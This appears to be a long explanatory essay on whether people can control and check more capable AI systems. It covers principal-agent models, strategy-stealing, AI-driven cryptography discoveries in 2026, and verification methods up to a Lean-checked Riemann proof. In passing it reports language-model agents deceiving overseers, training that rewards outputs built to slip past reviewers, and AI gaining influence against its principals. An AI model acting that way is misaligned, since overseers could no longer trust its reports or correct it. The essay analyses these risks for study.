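A cleverer agent is better for the person relying on it when their interests partly agree. When their interests conflict, it does her no harm if she knows this and can safely refuse its help. It makes her worse off only when she trusts it by mistake. Hanson therefore seems right that cleverness alone isn't the danger. The dispute is about whether people would know when to refuse.

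In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same research and found that it provides little evidence either way. One reason is that Hanson and Christiano were partly arguing about different things. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he didn't expect AI systems to earn unusually high information rents. He thought ordinary rents would be enough for AI systems to build up wealth and influence, and that the main harm would come later, when they used that wealth and influence. Economists wouldn't count that harm as a rent, just as they wouldn't if an employee bought a gun with her wages and shot her employer.

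Other AI risks come from accidents, and nearly all the models leave out what makes these dangerous, because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson cite Russell's example of a machine asked to make the oceans less acidic. It invents a catalyst that works quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and people suffocate. A model in which the principal already knows about the catalyst can't show how likely such an accident is.

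The research also rarely covers principals who reason less well than their agents. After a long search that included talking to specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers on this case. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. Results also vary a lot with small changes in a model's assumptions, so findings about employees may not apply to AI.

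Another assumption is that courts will enforce contracts. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, argues that people can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. A possible answer, which Carlier and Davidson credit to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, is that people would soon notice if they couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems, and would stop using them. That answer works for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it is weaker if the abuse is hard to see, or if a hospital or a government can no longer work without the system.

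Readers of Carlier and Davidson's post defended Hanson's side. One argued that ordinary employers are often unaware of what their agents could do, so economists would already have built models of this if it explained many real failures. But the economists whom Carlier and Davidson had consulted thought one could learn little from such models because the conclusion followed almost directly from the assumptions. For example, a model that assumes the principal has overlooked a disastrous action will predict a disaster.

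Hanson's child monarch also has protection that is missing from the example. A regent who steals from the treasury has to worry about relatives, judges and rival nobles, who are about as clever as he is. A child alone among advisers far cleverer than every other adult would be much worse off. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying kings killed by their own guards, which may be a closer comparison than most economic models.

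There is some direct evidence that AI agents' interests can diverge from their users'. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents disclosed information selectively or deceived the people overseeing them. Researchers designed many such tests to provoke this behaviour, so the results are better evidence that it can happen than of how often it happens.

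### Copying the stronger side

People might keep their influence even against very capable AI systems if they could do whatever those systems do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) describes the idea that for any strategy an AI system with different aims could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain about as much. If the assumption holds, people who began with 99% of the world's resources could expect to keep roughly that share. The name comes from a proof in game theory, where a player who moves first can sometimes borrow any winning strategy the opponent might have.

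Christiano treats this as an assumption that can fail. Some people might hand their resources to an AI system whose aims they had misjudged. A system that cared more about the distant future than people do might save and invest while they spent.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected that people can't copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano answers that they can tell their own AI system to gain influence for them and keep them in control of it, and leave the system to work out how. They would need a way to evaluate what it did, perhaps with help from other AI systems, but they wouldn't need to follow its reasoning. The assumption is more plausible with this answer, but it then depends on people having an AI system that is both as capable as its rivals and on their side. If they can't tell whether it is, they are in the same position as the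 principal who trusts her agent by mistake.

Even people who understand everything would face a further problem. Wei Dai illustrates it with a game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Players A and B each get 3 for winning and 0 if both lose. A gets 2 if B wins, but B gets 0 if A wins. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button gives a player a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

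On its turn, B would expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing, so it would press. A can work this out in advance.

| A's choice | What happens | A's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins 60% of the time | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses and wins 60% of the time | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 |

A's best choice is to surrender, even though it moves first and has every option B has. It would press the button instead if it valued B's victory at less than 1.8. Copying the other side works best in contests where one side's loss is always the other's gain. Here both sides can lose, and only A would rather see the other side win than have both lose. People who want the planet to survive could be in A's position against an AI system, or a government, that cares only about winning.

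### Law, competition and exit

People already manage many relationships in which the other side knows far more. Patients can't judge most of what a surgeon does, but the surgeon needs a licence and can face a lawsuit, and a patient with doubts can ask another doctor. Few shareholders could run the company they own, but shareholders rely on auditors and on laws about what directors must disclose, and they can sell their shares. Millions of people benefit from trusting surgeons and managers they couldn't supervise.

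Such protection also makes up for gaps in contracts, which can never cover every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that law and custom fill in much of what the two sides leave unsaid. An employee asked to cut heating costs knows without being told that she shouldn't damage the shop to do it. They suggest that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same unwritten rules.

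This is the best reason to doubt that a knowledge gap must lead to a loss of control. But patients and shareholders are safe largely because somebody else understands the work. Other doctors sit on licensing boards and give evidence in court, and auditors know how companies hide losses. If no person could follow an AI system's reasoning, these institutions would have to rely on other AI systems or judge by results. A second opinion is much less useful if both doctors consult the same model, because both may repeat its mistakes.

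Competition can either protect people or weaken them. Carlier and Davidson note that copying an AI system is much easier than training another skilled worker, so many systems could compete for the same job, which would limit their rents. But copies might also coordinate more easily, which Hanson lists among the things that make agents harder to manage. Competition between the companies that use AI also pushes each of them to give its systems more authority than it otherwise would.

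Exit has similar limits. An investor who distrusts one company can buy shares in another, and a user can change chatbots, but a country can't as easily leave an economy in which all its trading partners rely on AI.

### The people who hold the AI

An advantage for AI systems over everyone is different from an advantage for their owners over everyone else. Hanson and Christiano agree that most of the wealth AI creates could go to its owners, much as slave owners took most of what slaves produced. In that case, AI systems would keep only what they could extract as rents. If the danger is that a few companies become too powerful, governments can respond with competition law or disclosure rules. Those remedies would help much less if the companies had lost control of their systems.

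Two sets of discoveries in cryptography in late 2026 gave AI companies an advantage of this sort. One concerned lattice cryptography, which is intended to withstand quantum computers and protects data using mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. On 16 November Anthropic shared results from an internal Claude model with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, outsiders had only rumours for two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, an older and widely used form of encryption.

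Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day. The model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattices with a certain repeating structure. If a system has a fixed number of components, each of size n, the attack takes about n^O(log n) steps, so making the components larger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. The two standards at issue, ML-KEM and ML-DSA from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), keep n at 256 and add components instead, which makes the attack far harder. It would need vastly more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even their smallest versions. CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack, but still recommended continuing the move to this newer kind of encryption.

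Outside experts were therefore able to judge the discovery within two weeks of receiving it, though they used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost. They were less able to judge what Anthropic had not found. The company reported no better attack by ordinary computers, which is reassuring only if it looked hard for one. CIRG urged AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

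The other discoveries concerned encryption already in use, and the public learned much less about them. On 2 December US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in some current systems, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not name the systems. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had to infer which ones were weak from the methods that the official guidance told people to replace. His *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that a common type of elliptic-curve encryption was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA might still be adequate for a time. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing but could not share the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his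 advice to assume that anything using either method was affected. Website owners had no good way to choose between the two views.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not intend to publish their methods, and they planned to move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027.

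There is a good case for this secrecy, since a full account would have helped attackers before most organisations could protect themselves. But the two companies, some government officials and a few briefed outsiders such as Prince knew more than they would say, while everyone else guessed. AI had found the weaknesses, but these people held the advantage, and they could have closed much of the gap by disclosing what they knew.

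The episode also shows that the companies, though among the best informed in the world, were still subject to government control. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, had already halted the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. But the same government was also withholding information from the public. Soghoian argues that officials should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA.

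A company that publishes an AI's result can still keep its advantage. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrated the achievement but called it "a major problem" that the model was internal to OpenAI and not generally accessible. The solution followed a strategy close to one that three mathematicians had already suggested. Those mathematicians couldn't use the model for their next problem, even though OpenAI could build on their work.

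Releasing such models more widely would reduce the companies' advantage over other people, but not the models' advantage over everyone. In mathematics, the main downside would be the companies' loss of their lead. In cryptography, wider access would also help anyone looking for weaknesses to exploit.

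## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

People can rely on a more capable system much more safely if they can check its answers. That is practical only if checking takes less skill or effort than doing the work. Computer scientists have studied the difference between finding an answer and checking it since the early 1970s. For some problems, they can calculate how much work checking saves and prove that the check works even if whoever supplies the answer tries to cheat.

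### A puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check

Suppose a host wants to seat 100 wedding guests at three large tables and has a list of pairs to keep apart because they aren't on speaking terms. There are 3¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the guests, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so no computer could try them all. Clever methods skip most of the possibilities, but nobody knows one that stays fast for every list as the number of guests grows. If somebody hands her a finished plan, however, she only has to check that the two guests in each pair are at different tables, and her list can have at most 4,950 pairs.

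*Lecture 18* (Rao, 2024) defines NP, a class of yes-or-no questions, in terms of a prover and a verifier. If the answer to a question in NP is yes, the prover can supply short evidence that the verifier can check quickly. If the answer is no, nothing the prover supplies will pass the check. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without such help. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

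Internet security has long relied on a gap of this kind. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Anyone given the two primes can check them in a split second, but finding them from the product is practically impossible. This difficulty, too, is believed but not proved, and such beliefs can be wrong, as when AI companies found weaknesses in other encryption in 2026.

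The host can check a seating plan that keeps every pair apart, but if no such plan exists, there is no plan to check. Sometimes the reason is short, as when four guests all refuse to speak to one another and two of them would have to share a table. But nobody knows how to give a short explanation for every impossible list. Similarly, an attacker can demonstrate a security hole in a program by using it, but there is no equally simple way to demonstrate that a program has no holes.

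### Testing a calculation with coin tosses

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that a checker can save a lot of work by accepting a tiny risk of error. His test checks the result of matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B by the schoolbook method produces a million entries, each of which takes 1,000 multiplications, so the whole calculation takes a billion.

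Suppose someone claims that the product of A and B is C. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down a column r of 0s and 1s. She computes Br, then A(Br), and then Cr. If C is right, A(Br) and Cr must be equal. Each of these three products takes a million multiplications, so one round takes three million and 20 rounds take 60 million, about a seventeenth of the schoolbook total.

A wrong C passes each round at most half the time. Suppose its entry in row i and column j is off by d. The difference between row i of A(Br) and row i of Cr then includes d if toss j came up 1, but not if it came up 0. Whatever the other tosses were, the difference can't be zero in both cases, so at least one result of toss j exposes the mistake. The chance of passing all 20 rounds is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

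A wrong answer can pass this check by chance. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but suppose C has a 9 in place of the 8. If the tosses give r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (4, 10), and the checker misses the mistake. If they give r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (4, 8) and Cr is (4, 9), so the checker knows that C is wrong.

Recomputing a random sample of entries would work much less well. With 60 million multiplications, the checker could recompute 60,000 of the million entries, or 6%, so she would miss a single wrong entry 94% of the time. Sampling is good at finding widespread mistakes, but not a single one that somebody has hidden.

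Freivalds's guarantee doesn't depend on how the mistake arose, so the test catches deliberate errors as well as accidental ones. But the checker must keep her coin tosses secret until C is fixed, because someone who knew them in advance could easily construct a false C that passes.

The test also helps check longer calculations. *Proof of work certificates for high complexity* applies it to the determinant, a single number computed from a whole matrix. The prover finds the determinant by a fast method that uses many matrix products, and records each product. The verifier repeats the method but tests the recorded products instead of recomputing them.

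### Questioning a more powerful party

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover instead of reading a finished proof. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and a dishonest one must almost always fail to convince the verifier of a false claim. The second condition must hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power, according to Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs*.

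Suppose a formula has 100 inputs, each either 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the total of its values over all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The verifier could never add up that many values, but she can test the claim using the sum-check protocol.

1. She asks the prover for a formula in one variable that gives the subtotal for each value of the first input. Its values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed total.
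2. She picks a random number from a huge range and puts it into that formula. The result is a new claimed total, for the original formula with the first input set to that number and 99 inputs left.
3. She does the same for each remaining input. Once every input has a number, she works out the original formula herself and compares the result with the last claim.

If the original total is false, the prover has to send a false formula, because the true subtotals wouldn't add up to that total. The formulas are polynomials, and two different polynomials with no power higher than three agree at no more than three points. So each random number the verifier picks will almost certainly leave him with another false claim to defend, until they reach a value that she can calculate and check against his claim. If she picks each number from about 2⁶¹ possibilities, his chance of going undetected is less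 than one in a quadrillion.

A total of this kind can be the number of seating plans that work, so a prover can convince the wedding host that no plan works. He couldn't do that by showing her any plan.

Adi Shamir built on this technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a verifier with limited time can check a prover's answer by questioning the prover. PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with limited memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a long board game with a fixed limit on moves. A written proof might have to cover every possible reply by the opponent, which could make it far too long to read. A verifier who asks random questions can still be convinced in a reasonable time.

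Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022) describes one possible use of proof systems, in which a phone monitors an untrusted supercomputer. For decades this was possible only in theory, because a straightforward version would have taken trillions of years to prove even a short computation correct. Proving has since become fast enough for practical use, though it still takes much more work than doing the calculation.

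Many of the practical systems offer a weaker guarantee. Computer scientists call them arguments rather than proofs, because false "proofs" exist but finding one should take an enormous amount of computing power. That assumption may be safe with a human cheat, but it is riskier with a prover who might know more mathematics than the system's designers. Several of the designs Thaler covers depend on the discrete logarithm problem. Elliptic-curve encryption depends on it too, and Filippo Valsorda thinks AI has probably broken or greatly weakened a common type of this encryption.

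### Becoming convinced without learning why

A verifier can become almost certain of a claim while learning nothing about why it is true. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, shows his friend one, and hides it again. Then he shows either the same ball or the other one, chosen at random, and asks his friend whether he switched.

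If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers the man can be confident that the balls differ, yet he doesn't know which one is red and is no better at telling them apart.

Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. The man learns nothing else from his friend's answers, because he knew each time whether he had switched and could have written down the correct answers himself. The two friends could also have staged the test this way, so a recording of it would convince nobody else. Thaler notes that cryptographers can in principle turn any argument into a zero-knowledge one. Verification can therefore be extremely reliable without any understanding.

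The test also establishes only that the friend can tell the balls apart, not that he does it by their colour. If both balls were red and one had a small scratch, a friend who noticed the scratch would answer correctly every time.

### The need for an exact specification

All these methods need an exact specification of what the output must satisfy, with nothing left to judgement. For Freivalds's checker it is the equation AB = C, and for the host it is her list of pairs. A specification can still omit things that matter, so a plan that satisfies the host's list may put her grandmother next to the loudspeakers.

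In the discussion of his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives the example of buying a fridge. He can't write down a test that only the best fridge for him, judged by his long-term values, would pass. Even a mathematical proof that a fridge was the best wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. A reader replied that nobody has stated the choice as a computational problem, so the difficulty isn't a lack of computing power. That seems right, so a faster computer or a cleverer form of interactive proof wouldn't solve it.

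Software lies somewhere in between. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato give a precise version of the common belief that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements someone else supplies. But someone has to supply those statements, and Wentworth says that when he hires a programmer, writing exactly what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the program.

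### The dispute over AI

Christiano has argued that people could safely hand much of their research to AI, partly because evaluating ideas is easier than having them. Wentworth disputes this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people have generalized too much from NP, which by definition contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anybody can do this, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

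Christiano replied that if he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he may be unable to measure it, but he can ask for a taller one. In the same way, he can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Other readers suggested that whoever writes the program should also have to prove that it stops. This works for another example in the thread, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Such a number is easy to make but hard to recognise, and the person who made it can provide the primes as proof.

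Wentworth's better argument is that adversaries look for the cases a checker gets wrong. He says that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss mistakes, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if the penalty for missing one were death. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

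They also disagreed about software. Christiano accepted that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but pointed out that it is usually easy to confirm one someone else has found. AI systems could do the searching. Another reader objected that fixing reported holes never establishes that none are left. The evidence is one-way, as in the seating puzzle.

Christiano asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to recognise even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of them is very weak evidence that they are rare. That is true, but on its own it would make Christiano's view impossible to test. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth becomes known anyway, such as when someone proves a hole exists by breaking in. He had also looked at entries to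 a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that even laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. So far this favours Christiano on software, although human programmers wrote the contest entries, not a system far more capable than the people checking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the AI research institute MIRI, argues in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can't check the plans of a system that is smarter than they are in the relevant field. The system considers options they would never think of, and its plans rely on facts they don't know. In his example, people in the thirteenth century could have studied the complete design of an air conditioner and still not have understood why the air came out cold. They could have switched it on to test it, but Yudkowsky is concerned with plans that might kill everyone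 if they fail, which would leave no second try.

He also argues that if people can foresee every effect of a system's plan, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field. The seating puzzle is consistent with this. The host can check a plan she could never have found, but she checks only whether it separates the pairs on her list, not everything that will happen at the wedding. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible when people try to foresee all of a plan's effects, but much less plausible when they check only a few chosen ones.

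Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong and certainly overconfident. In his experience, research in almost every field is much easier to check than to do. Confirming that general relativity explains the known facts is far easier than inventing the theory, and testing a graphics chip is far easier than building one. But he adds that judging a machine learning paper, for example, may take data that the paper doesn't contain, such as the results of independent replications. Christiano made these arguments in 2022, before the AI proofs and designs that people now have to check, and he later withdrew from public debate when he went to work for the US government.

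Even when checking an answer is easier than finding it, checking may still be too hard. If a team would need 10,000 years to produce a design, and checking it is a thousand times faster, the check takes ten years. There is some evidence that checking gets harder as AI systems improve. When researchers had language models check answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, the checkers caught the mistakes of weak models more easily than those of strong ones.

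In a later post, Wentworth says he thinks most of the things in his house are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, his neck gets sore at his desk because his chair and screen are badly positioned, and it takes him some time to work out why. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. A reader replied that this matters only if making a better chair is easier than noticing what is wrong with this one. That is a fair answer for furniture. But in the replies to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that with AI, a single property that people can't verify can be enough to make delegation unsafe if their survival depends on it.

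### Honest errors and outputs built to pass

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the checker has to catch honest mistakes or flawed work selected to pass the check. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of flawed reports. A report with an honest mistake has a 1% chance of getting past her. But if a system can produce 500 flawed reports and keep whichever one passes, and each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one gets through is about 99.3%.

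Developers who reward a model whenever its work passes a check are searching for work that passes, and they may reinforce ways of getting bad work past the check even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A reviewer's record of catching honest mistakes is then a poor guide to how well she will catch this kind of bad work. Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to, because if one reviewer misses a problem due to a blind spot, the others may share it.

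Freivalds's test holds up much better against repeated attempts. If the checker tosses her coins again for each answer, someone who submits 500 wrong answers has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting any of them accepted. She has no habits or blind spots to exploit, because nothing a cheat learns from one round of tosses helps with the next.

### A proof, a chip and a national policy

Mathematical proof is the best example for Christiano's side. If a proof is written in a formal language, software such as Lean can check every step, so it matters very little whether the author was careless or deceptive. Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check reliably. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, which was an honest one. Even with a formal proof, Wentworth's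 objection still applies to the statement being proved, because a person has to confirm that it is the theorem they wanted.

A chip design can be specified exactly for some purposes but not others. Engineers can state precisely what a multiplication circuit should do, and they can measure how fast the finished chip runs and how hot it gets. Tests work well against accidental errors. If a design fault affects one input in a million, the chance that ten million random tests all miss it is less than 1 in 20,000.

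Testing is less likely to find a hidden fault. Suppose the design contains a circuit that leaks a password when it receives one particular 64-bit number. A machine that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them. Christiano's reply works if somebody finds the circuit, because the engineers can enter the number and watch what happens. Otherwise they would have to inspect the design against a specification that also covers what the chip must *not* do. Such a specification is hard to make complete, because the chip might, for example, leak the password through tiny changes in the power it uses.

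Most of the advantages of checking disappear for a national policy. Suppose an AI system proposes a thirty-year reform of state pensions. Officials can check its arithmetic, and lawyers can check whether it conflicts with existing law. But the result depends on how millions of people will change their saving and working habits, and there is no agreed standard for what is fair between generations.

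Waiting may not settle the matter either. One of Wentworth's examples is a product that 100 workers build together and that fails if any of them makes a mistake. When it fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether his own part was to blame. A pension system has many more parts, and a recession could ruin a good reform or hide the faults of a bad one. Hydrogenated vegetable oil was a single product with measurable effects on health, yet food companies sold it for decades before researchers established how much it damaged people's hearts.

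Christiano's advice to send back anything unclear is still useful. A government can refuse a plan that its officials can't follow, and ask rival experts to look for faults. By refusing, it would lose whatever the system could have achieved with facts and methods that nobody else understood, and it might be reluctant to refuse if it expected other countries to accept such plans. Most policies are also easier to reverse than the plans that worry Yudkowsky. Ministers can try a reform in one region and stop if it goes badly, although a small two-year trial won't reveal much about how people will behave over thirty years.

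Officials can most easily catch honest mistakes, such as a wrong birth rate or a tax counted twice. A plan that was redrafted thousands of times until economists found it convincing would be much harder to judge, because their approval would no longer be good evidence that it was sound.

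## Can people trust a proof that nobody understands?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with a four-page note and no paper explaining the argument. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge said he had not yet mastered large parts of the proof. He and Claude had drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it.

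The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody could yet explain the proof from beginning to end. The communities relied on programs that had checked every step, and on a statement of the theorem short enough for people to read.

### The hypothesis

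Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for roughly how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far off that formula can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld derived from it in 1976 shows that the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

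Riemann's own version is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number, which one can picture as a point on a plane, with its real part giving the horizontal position and its imaginary part the vertical one. The sum settles on a finite value only if the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other point except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and the hypothesis is that they all have a real part of ½. Each of these other zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the ripples stay small only if none of the zeros has a real part greater than ½.

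Computers had already found trillions of zeros on the line, but no amount of searching could rule out an exception further up.

### What Lean's kernel does

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, if the list contains A and "A implies B", the next line may be B. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that mathematicians adopted this definition but don't write their papers that way. They usually leave out the steps that a trained reader can fill in.

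Lean makes such complete proofs practical. A person or an AI system writes the proof in Lean's programming language, and Lean expands it until every step is explicit. A small part of the software, the kernel, then checks each step against fixed rules.

Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. People had already understood a written proof of that theorem for decades, but for the Riemann hypothesis the formal proof came first.

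### Four questions about the code

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria.

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can process all of it without errors?
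3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it get past the kernel by way of a bug?

The statement was the easiest to settle, because Mathlib already contained one that specialists in Lean and number theory had examined. Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit his proof.

Compiling mainly required computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got identical results. Lean code can also run commands on the computer that compiles it, which is a risk if nobody has read the code. The communities therefore ran the later checks on an export, a file that holds only the finished proof and can't run anything.

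Code that compiles can still prove the wrong thing. An author could define a new "zeta function" that is never zero, or add the hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. To rule this out, volunteers made a separate file containing only the statement and Mathlib's definitions. Two programs compared this statement with the one Alpöge's code proves, and they matched. The proof also uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

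Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had results for the separate checks by the evening of the day Alpöge announced the proof. He gives them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Check | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 175,187 files | No errors |
| Lean's own kernel | Every file, one at a time | Accepted |
| nanoda, a separate checker written in the language Rust | The whole exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
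| con-leche, a checker with its own proof of correctness | The whole exported proof, about 1.47 million definitions and theorems | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, another separate checker | Every file, one at a time | Accepted, after five files needed a higher limit on computing steps |
| Comparison of statements | Five theorems | All matched |

Maier says that two slower runs, in which Lean's own kernel checked the whole export in one piece, had not finished by the morning of 22 November, but that no checker had rejected anything. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports that he repeated the main checks on other computers and found no errors.

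The proof soon became much easier to check. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a version that he, some colleagues and Claude had rewritten in about 76,000 lines. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an ordinary computer can process it in one to two hours, whereas the original took a powerful cloud machine 21 hours. Lean could check the new proof from scratch, so nobody had to confirm that it was faithful to the original.

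Even 76,000 lines of Lean don't explain much to a reader. Rubinstein's unfinished guide to the argument is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 steps that it doesn't prove.

### The lines that people have to read

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement its writer intended. The Xena post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean counts 0 as one of them. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

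Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes clauses one at a time from the statements in the Riemann release, which take up about twenty lines. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is that every zero of ζ has real part ½, with exceptions for the negative even numbers and for s = 1. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0.

Removing the exception for s = 1 changes nothing, but only by luck. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the construction in Mathlib gives about −0.977 there. If it had given 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" without the exception would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built the construction and described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), left out the exception when Loeffler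 first announced a formal statement. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed the problem.

Alpöge's release also proves a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that help to count primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, .... It supplies its own statements of this result, so they have not had the years of scrutiny that Mathlib's have. The communities certified only the original hypothesis, although Sutherland's comparison covered the generalised theorems too. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about wider families of functions, which the release doesn't cover.

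A single symbol matters in these statements. One of the simplest L-functions adds up only the odd terms of the zeta function:

1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + … = (1 − 1/2^s) ζ(s).

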